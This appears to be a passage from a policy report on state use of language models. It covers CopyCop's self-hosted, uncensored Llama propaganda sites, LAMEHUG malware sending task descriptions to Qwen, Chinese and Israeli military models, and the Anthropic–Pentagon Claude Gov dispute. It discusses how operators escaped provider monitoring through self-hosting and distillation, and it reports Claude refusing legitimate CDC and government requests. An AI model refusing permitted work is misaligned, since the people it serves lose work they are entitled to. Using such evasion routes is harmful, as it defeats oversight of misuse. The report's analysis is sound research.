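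Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the think tank but has never taken money from anyone called Yuri. State bodies other than the GRU may also be involved. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, a separate leak points to coordination between Storm-1516 and Russia's Presidential Administration.

### The sites and their model

By September 2025, Recorded Future had found at least 200 new CopyCop sites that year, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany. At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 as American ones. The network had also begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

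Most of the articles are real news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. They make each site look like an ordinary newspaper, which makes the fabricated stories the operators add later more believable.

Recorded Future believes that CopyCop used one of two uncensored versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Dougan had spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama, and a script visible in one of his television interviews starts software for running models locally. Recorded Future partly guessed which versions he used, picking the two most popular ones that fitted his description.

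Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, checked the attribution to Llama 3 using 2,646 French articles from 84 sites. They had seven models rewrite the articles and compared the changes, because models tend to change AI-written prose less than human prose. The results supported the attribution but suggested that CopyCop had also used Mistral models.

Dougan complained that Western models were biased. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said there were no very good models to "amplify Russian news" and called for training models on the Russian perspective. He may also have worried about losing his accounts, since newspapers had already named him.

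Dougan still used some hosted models. Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *Dougan-Leak* that he also used Claude and Qwen. Claude suggested natural-sounding French for a planned website about free speech. Dougan mass-produced articles on his own servers, but he revealed the scale to Claude's American developer when he mentioned in another request that he was producing 43,000 a month.

### What CopyCop gained

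Dougan is the only source for the figure of 43,000 articles a month, which would mean about one a minute. The leak does contain a program that filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles, using stored instructions to write as a "pro-Russian journalist". A hosted model might not have refused much of this work, because rewriting news is an ordinary task. Monitoring would have been a bigger obstacle, since a provider could notice thousands of similar requests for pro-Russian rewrites.

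Self-hosting probably saved little money. If each article took 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, 43,000 articles would cost about $770 at the prices most hosts charged for Kimi K3, and far less with a model as small as CopyCop's. Dougan complained in 2025 of a budget of around $3,000 a month. His model was also cheap to run privately, because eight billion weights at four bits each take up four gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary gaming computer.

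The clearest gain was secrecy, because no AI company could read the instructions or close the account. But some of the instructions appeared on the sites. One French article included the model's ten-point checklist of its own compliance. The requirements included condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, speaking well of Putin and not mentioning other media. Icard and colleagues found stray text, including notes to the operator and fragments of English, in 238 articles, or 9 percent of the total.

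Recorded Future also traced the sites through shared servers and registration details, which self-hosting a model does not hide. Because Dougan kept the work on his own machines, he also had to protect it himself. The hackers later exposed chats, documents and saved prompts together, which is more than an AI provider would normally see.

The sites' articles were poor. They quoted people in about 11 percent of sentences, against 32 percent in the mainstream French articles that Icard and colleagues used for comparison. Their prose was vaguer and more negative, and one article turned bicycle thefts into an attack on Macron's government. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals made the model worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but small models make such mistakes anyway, and a human editor would have caught most of them.

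As small models improve, this kind of operation may become harder to detect from its mistakes. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small models on ordinary hardware could maintain a stable persona over many messages, but also suggested that this consistency could help investigators detect them.

### Who sees the stories

Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks. CopyCop's stories regularly reach categories three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and have previously reached category five. But the AI-written articles seem to have contributed little to this reach directly.

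In June 2024 Recorded Future found little or no sharing of CopyCop's new AI-generated content on social media. By September 2025, only six of the network's 35 new American sites had carried its own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news.

The stories that spread were mostly deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers. The think tank probably prepared much of this material, and pro-Russian influencers promoted it. The language model supplied background content that made the sites look real. This may have made the stories more believable, but nobody has measured how many people would have believed them on emptier sites.

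Matryoshka, another Russian campaign, used fake media reports before German state elections in 2026 but reached hardly anyone, according to *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026). Storm-1516 also targeted German state elections that year and spread false claims about three Democratic candidates for the US Senate, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026).

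Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, linked the operation to more false claims about the war in 2025 than the state outlets RT and Sputnik. This count is frequently cited as a measure of the campaign's size, but it does not measure how many people the campaign reached, because a claim seen by ten people would count as much as one seen by millions.

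Operations that used a safeguarded model have also spread widely. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in media outlets. It rated them four and five out of six for severity (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). They were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact. Getting real outlets to publish a story probably matters more than having a model that never refuses, although OpenAI could at least see these operations and end their access.

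### Chatbots as an audience

Dougan also wanted AI systems to find and repeat his articles, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated narratives from his network 32 percent of the time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By August 2026, popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and did better than search engines in a test by NPR and NewsGuard (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

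Two months later, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported much worse results. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. The organisation chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which probably explains most of the difference. Publishing large numbers of cheaply produced articles may therefore have more effect on obscure subjects than on Ukraine, where chatbots can find plenty of other reporting. The 70 percent figure covers Kremlin-aligned sites in general, so it doesn't show how much CopyCop contributed.

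### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, received reports of suspicious emails sent to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The attached file installed LAMEHUG, which steals information from Windows computers.

CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of the GRU. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not explain this attribution. Outsiders therefore have less to go on in assessing the malware's link to the GRU than CopyCop's, for which there is a public record of messages and payments.

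LAMEHUG contained written descriptions of tasks instead of the commands that malware normally contains. It sent the descriptions through Hugging Face's online service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model turned them into commands for examining the infected computer and collecting data.

MITRE ATT&CK's entry *LAMEHUG* (April 2026) describes the malware as the first known to build AI directly into its attack in this way. Splunk, a security software company, called it unusually sophisticated and said it adapted its behaviour to avoid detection. That seems exaggerated, because the malware's developers had written the task descriptions in advance. The model might word a command differently each time, which could defeat a search for an exact match, but it didn't choose new goals based on what it found.

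An experienced hacking group could have written these commands itself. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) summarises an analysis that described the attack as an apparent proof of concept, which fits the model's modest role.

### What the host could see

LAMEHUG's requests went through Hugging Face, so the company could have seen their text, access tokens and source IP addresses. It could have revoked the tokens and helped investigators find infected computers. Without the service, the malware could not have obtained new commands, though it would already have sent out any data it had stolen.

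LAMEHUG's requests would have been hard to detect. Programmers and system administrators constantly ask for commands that list files or describe a computer, so a single request might have looked harmless. Identical requests from many unrelated addresses would have been more suspicious. CERT-UA received its first warning from people who reported the emails.

APT28 may have accepted this exposure for convenience. At four bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 16 gigabytes, far too large to send as an email attachment. The group could have run the model on its own server, but infected machines would have had to contact an unfamiliar address. Connections to Hugging Face would attract less attention in an office where people use AI tools.

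| | CopyCop | LAMEHUG |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | Probably removed before CopyCop obtained it | Apparently intact |
| Outside observer of the requests | None for the private model | Hugging Face |
| Output | Many rewritten articles | Short commands |
| Likely saving | Writers' time, and perhaps hosting fees | Little, for an experienced group |
| Main weakness | Poor articles that exposed their instructions | Dependence on a service that could cut it off |

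The absence of refusals probably didn't help LAMEHUG, since its requests were ordinary and it used Alibaba's standard version of the model. It benefited from easy access to a capable model through a host that didn't stop the requests in time. An uncensored model was more useful to CopyCop, but the operation's main advantage was that no provider could monitor or ban it.

By contrast, Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, apparently used Claude against Ukraine in 2026, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). Like the Chinese state-linked group in 2025, it chose a hosted model despite the monitoring.

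In spring 2024, a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, commissioned a system to search news and social media for signs of dissent, Meduza (2026) reports. The system was based on a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 2, so Meta had no way to shut it down. But the FSB still needed a contractor who could make it work, and the project collapsed after a year and a half.

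## Intelligence services that run their own models: China's military and Israel's Unit 8200

The FSB wanted its Llama-based system to read more news and social media than its staff could. China's military and Unit 8200, the part of Israeli military intelligence that intercepts communications, have turned to language models for much the same reason. Both have trained models themselves, so no outside company decides what those models will answer.

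### Where a model fits into intelligence work

Agencies usually describe intelligence work as a cycle. For each step, the table lists uses that Puscas and Chinese military researchers have proposed and the errors that seem most likely.

| Step | What people do | How a model can help | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Decide what they need to know | Summarises an unfamiliar subject and suggests questions | Relies on out-of-date training data |
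| Collection | Intercept calls, take satellite images, gather public material | Filters what comes in, in many languages | Discards something important or accepts a forgery |
| Processing | Transcribe, translate and index the material | Handles far more of it than the staff could | Misreads slang or dialect |
| Analysis | Judge what the material means | Finds links between scattered records and suggests other explanations | Invents a link |
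| Reporting | Write for the people who will decide | Drafts summaries and answers follow-up questions | Presents a guess as a fact |

The gain is probably largest in processing, where agencies have too much material. People in Unit 8200 described one of its programmes with the phrase "a million calls an hour", according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. If each call lasted only a minute, nearly 17,000 people would have to listen at once to keep up. Mistakes in processing are also relatively easy to correct, because an analyst who doubts a translation can go back to the recording.

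Mistakes in analysis are harder to catch. An agency can reduce them by having the model look up documents before it answers, but Puscas explains that the model can still invent things.

Even a very accurate model that searches for dangerous people can flag mostly harmless ones, because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose an agency screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and its model correctly judges 99 percent of those 1,000 and 99 percent of everyone else. The model will find 990 of the 1,000, but it will also flag 9,990 people who are planning nothing. Only about one in eleven of those flagged will be a real threat. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agency does to the people flagged, since a second look by an analyst does much less harm than an arrest.

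### ChatBIT and the patents

In June 2024 researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, a model they had adapted from Meta's Llama 13B, which is small enough to run on a gaming computer. ChatBIT specialises in open-source intelligence, the practice of drawing conclusions from public material such as news reports and social media. The researchers claimed it could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future (Haver, 2025).

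The same researchers warned that existing language models made up too much information to be used directly in open-source intelligence, but hoped that specialised training would help. Their paper is good evidence that people working for the Chinese military had downloaded Llama and retrained it, but it doesn't show that any intelligence unit used the retrained model.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes plans by China's military to go beyond summarising the news and combine satellite feeds, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications in support of joint operations. A patent from a research academy of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, shows how such a system might work. The academy applied for it in October 2024 and received it in May 2025.

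The inventors start with a military model based on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. They collect five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical information about weapons. From these they make nine datasets, which they use to build two further collections. The first continuously receives new intelligence, and the system draws on it to answer questions. The second contains sample instructions and answers that military specialists check and the developers use to fine-tune the model.

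The design addresses two of the weaknesses in the table. Looking up fresh intelligence makes the model less dependent on old training data, and the specialists can remove bad examples before the model learns from them. The inventors claim the system could help at every stage of the intelligence cycle, but people can patent a system without showing that it works well or that anyone has built it.

Other military patent applications from late 2024 are more limited. One covers a model that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and another covers using small Llama models to process satellite data.

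According to OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had also trained their own systems on answers from hosted American models, made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Safeguards could easily miss this practice, called distillation, because the individual questions may be harmless.

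### What the Chinese military has bought and used

Papers and patents show what researchers would like to do. Haver also examined procurement records and contractors' statements, which reveal more about actual use. The table lists the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT | Researchers adapted a downloaded model |
| Patent | NORINCO's military model | Engineers designed a system in detail |
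| Procurement records | Generative AI for open-source, scientific and technical intelligence | The military has probably bought such tools |
| Contractor's statement | An open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek | The military is probably using one, if the seller is telling the truth |

Haver thinks China's military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. The conclusion that it uses them for intelligence rests on one contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek model for that purpose. Haver also thinks the military and its suppliers have very likely built intelligence tools on models from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and from several other Chinese and foreign developers. It is unclear how widely these tools are used or whether they improve intelligence work.

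Haver warns that companies selling these tools have an incentive to exaggerate. For example, the Chinese firm Jing'an said it had tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days in early 2026. American officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate US stealth communications. The firm itself describes cross-checking large amounts of ship and flight data, which would be much easier.

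If Meta had never released Llama, the researchers behind ChatBIT would probably have lost some time and then used a Chinese model. Several of the patents mention Chinese models alongside Llama, so it is doubtful that Meta gave China's military something it couldn't have obtained elsewhere. The military is even less likely to need Meta's models today. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models.

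Developers train Chinese models to conform to Communist Party ideology, which Haver points out could make intelligence analysis less objective. Chinese police researchers, by contrast, worry that ChatGPT might spread "Western capitalist values" among intelligence staff. An agency that controls its model's output can also end up with a model that produces the analysis its commanders want.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

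The evidence about Israel comes mainly from officials and intelligence sources who spoke to journalists. In March 2025 the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine published a joint investigation into a large language model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

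The Israeli army set up a team to study generative AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and would not let the unit install it in an offline system. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the dialects people speak on the phone, so the unit decided to train its own. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said the unit set out to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

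Progress was slow until the Gaza war began in October 2023. The army then called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which gave Unit 8200 expertise that few organisations outside the largest companies had.

One source said the unit trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from surveillance. This is not much by commercial standards: Puscas mentions a public training dataset of 30 trillion tokens, probably at least a hundred times as much text. But transcripts of private phone calls are rarely available online, so the unit had data that no company could easily match. Even a call asking someone to come out and meet a friend by the school was useful as an example of how people speak.

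The main purpose was to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met, instead of searching several databases. He also said such models often give answers that make no sense. A false report of a meeting could make an innocent person a suspect, and an officer who trusted the system might not check the original records.

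Training the model raises a privacy problem even before anyone uses it. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that Unit 8200 was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime and using it to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. An intelligence source said the technology could be used to track human rights activists or monitor Palestinian construction, as well as to prevent shootings.

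Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank, where they transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and searched them for signs of anger or "troublemaking". Commanders who knew no Arabic could now read intercepted conversations without going through the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources said that these tools, together with large-scale surveillance, had significantly increased the number of arrests.

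This saved time, but it also removed linguists who might have noticed a joke or a mistranslation. Such errors may never be discovered, because Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence. Some sources thought accuracy was a less pressing problem than the number of arrests. One said, "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

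The investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed the large model, which was still in training in the second half of 2024. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a New York Times report, published the month after the investigation, on an Arabic chatbot that the unit used to analyse reactions across the Arabic-speaking world after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in September 2024. If this was the same model, the unit was using it while still training it. The chatbot sometimes missed modern slang and once produced pictures of pipes instead of weapons, so intelligence officers specialising in dialects had to correct it.

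The army has since added a division that develops language models from data on combat, logistics and personnel, according to Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions*. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a classified AI platform that searches surveillance data for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders, but did not say whether it uses a language model. The evidence of operational use is stronger for Israel than for China, though much of it comes from officials who may want their technology to sound formidable.

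### How Microsoft cut off part of the unit's access

Unit 8200 trained its own model but also relied on outside companies. From 2022 it stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls. The army also bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure, although OpenAI had earlier refused to deal with the unit directly. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI and cloud services rose sharply during the war.

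The Guardian revealed the phone-call archive on 6 August 2025. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft's investigators examined the company's own financial records, documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. The company reached its decision without looking at the data, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A cloud company that promises not to look at a customer's files may know how much storage the customer uses but not what is in it. Anthropic, by contrast, could read the requests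 that the Chinese hacking group sent to Claude and work out who the victims were.

Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI tools for analysis, according to Israel Hayom (2025). It probably kept the recordings, because it used the fifty days between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's announcement to move its data. Ynet put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes and reported that it might be going to Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the army commented.

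Israeli military officials said that the unit had expected the decision, which had not damaged the army's capabilities, though they had an obvious reason to say so. Israel Hayom reported that moving to another provider would take time, so the unit may have suffered some disruption even if it kept everything.

The ban was also narrow. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud and AI services, including translation. Translation was one of the main uses of the army's smaller models in the West Bank. The digital rights group Access Now and other organisations complained that Microsoft had not said which services it had suspended and which remained available.

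Microsoft's statements do not concern the Arabic model. If the unit keeps the model's weights on its own computers, it can continue using them whatever Microsoft does.

The affair had consequences inside Microsoft. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch left in May 2026 after an internal review of the branch's work with the defence ministry. Microsoft also began strengthening its checks on national security customers before signing contracts. These checks may do more good than cutting off a customer later, because they happen before the customer has collected anything on Microsoft's servers.

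Berger (2025) warns in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them. Israel already seems to be reducing its reliance, which would make suppliers' threats to withdraw less effective. Omer Benjakob, a reporter for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told Michigan Public (2026) that Israel was probably well ahead of the United States in building independent military AI, partly to avoid disputes with suppliers. In November 2026 the head of Israel's national AI directorate presented a plan for a national model so that electricity, water and hospitals would not depend on foreign companies, according to Walla's *מדינה שלא שולטת ב-AI שלה לא שולטת בעצמה* (2026).

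### Why refusals matter little

An agency that trains its own model can leave out refusals altogether, or train the model to refuse only when an officer lacks the right clearance.

Public chatbots would not refuse most of the agency's requests, since they routinely translate conversations and summarise news articles. The harm in the West Bank came from whose conversations the army collected and what commanders did with the translations, and a model can't determine either from a transcript. The main advantage of a private model is that the agency can use it on secret material without sending that material to a company. Goshen likewise said that a security agency could not work with a service like ChatGPT and needed a system cut off from other networks.

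The law could restrict such a system, but courts in many democracies tend to defer to the government on national security. Berger thinks Israel's internal checks are also unlikely to work well, because Unit 8200 is under pressure to expand its surveillance after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He therefore sees technology companies as an important outside check, though he asks whether they are well placed to decide which surveillance is legitimate.

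Internal rules work only if people follow them. The Israeli army told the journalists that it used technology through "a rigorous process led by professionals". But sources had previously described human review as a "rubber stamp" in the case of Lavender, an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender was not a chatbot. The army knew that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which on a list that long would mean thousands of people. The army has been more cautious with Genie, an internal chatbot for command centres. Its developers called it a trial version and did not yet fully trust it for decisions, according to Ynet's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*.

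Former British and American security officials told the investigation that Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries in using AI for intelligence analysis. This apparent difference is probably due more to the rules and the pressures of war than to the technology, since the CIA has its own chatbot for open-source material and British agencies are developing models too.

In 2023 researchers at China's Academy of Military Science complained that there was too little suitable text for training models in defence science and technology, and that state secrets were difficult to use. A model trained on secrets might reveal them to any officer who can question it. An agency can avoid this by giving different offices different models, but then no single model has access to all the agency's information.

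Public material is easier to obtain but easier for an enemy to tamper with. The same researchers worried that rivals would use AI to produce fake technical documents that would mislead Chinese analysts. An agency that relies on a model to read everything may take in more of these forgeries than one whose analysts choose what to read.

Agencies can also trust their tools too much. Berger quotes the writer Ran Heilbrunn's criticism that, before the 7 October attack, Unit 8200 had come to treat speech-to-text software and Google Search as substitutes for fluency in Arabic. More capable models could make that mistake more tempting, because an officer who doesn't know Arabic can't tell when a fluent Hebrew translation is wrong.

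## Models supplied to a government on looser terms: Claude Gov and the Pentagon dispute

Unit 8200 trained its own model after OpenAI turned it away, but American agencies could buy one. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security customers. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using it since March of that year. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms and went to court, which made public many details that suppliers and agencies normally keep private.

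### What makes Claude Gov different

According to Anthropic, the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". They are also meant to be better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages and dialects that agencies care about. The reduced refusals make sense because analysts with the right clearance routinely read classified documents, whereas someone who pastes a document marked "Top Secret" into a public chatbot probably shouldn't have it.

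Before it changed the model, Anthropic began changing the terms. In 2024 it offered two Claude 3 models to American intelligence agencies, with contract exceptions that allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* says the company considers an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic and how much independent oversight it has. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stay in place.

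The Pentagon's terms were looser than that policy suggests. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The word "malicious" in the public policy may leave room for lawful military hacking, but few readers would have guessed that Anthropic allowed it.

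Changing the contract terms doesn't change what the model will answer. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic did not object to the agency's work and helped fix the problem. A contract can also forbid something that the model would do if asked.

The court order describes three layers of safeguards on commercial Claude and how they differ on Claude Gov. The last row of the table also lists a power Anthropic has over its hosted models.

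| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses many harmful requests | Keeps some of this training but refuses less with classified material |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | General rules, which Anthropic can enforce by closing accounts | Looser rules in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
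| Later control | Anthropic can change or withdraw the model | Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model already in use |

Claude Gov is therefore similar to a downloaded model in that Anthropic hands it over and the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs it where Anthropic can't read the prompts. Microsoft, by contrast, could switch off some of Unit 8200's cloud services. The Pentagon still depends on Anthropic for newer models, since the old one can't be updated like ordinary software.

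Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Outsiders can't repeat the tests or find out how often the model refuses, because only people who work in classified environments have access. Neither outsiders nor Anthropic can check whether users keep to the contract, so the Pentagon and its contractors are the only judges of their own compliance.

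### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

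Both limits had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude. During that time, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He argued that today's models are too unreliable, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a rule that allows every lawful use would let the government use AI to combine them, which could produce a full picture of anyone's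 life.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no other vendor had ever raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

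About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal letter the same day.

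### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

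The two courts gave their main rulings a month apart.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because it stated its terms openly | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
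| Chance to respond | The government should have given one first | A fair chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, because it is much harder to call an American supplier an "adversary" than "any person". Both courts could be right about the law each applied, but they can't easily both be right about free speech, since they were judging the same conduct by the same officials.

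The two rulings also presented the facts about Claude differently. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. In California, the government backed away from this claim and did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's remaining complaint was that the Pentagon could no longer trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

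The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) put more weight on the model's training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court had examined one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that it involved the commercial model, so it is weak evidence about how Claude Gov behaves. But it shows that a government user can run into a refusal nobody intended.

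The majority read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" and deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and argues that the ruling endangers ordinary licensing terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising, but the concern is reasonable because most software comes with conditions on its use.

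The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. It doesn't revive Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could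 still lose after a rehearing.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the department was cutting ties with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and keep running its own safety systems on them.

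Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government later cited in court. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, but the disagreement is substantive. A limit tied to existing law allows anything the law allows, including the use of purchased data that worried him, and it loosens if the law or the department's policy does. But if OpenAI does run its own filters, it has a technical safeguard that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov, and it may have kept more practical control despite its looser contract.

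Less is public about the other two companies. Press reports in February said xAI, the maker of Grok, had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Reports in the spring described a Google agreement that allowed use for any lawful government purpose, discouraged the two disputed uses and gave Google no veto. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the language discouraging those uses binds the Pentagon.

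Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' direction and filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic before the D.C. Circuit.

### What is known about use in military operations

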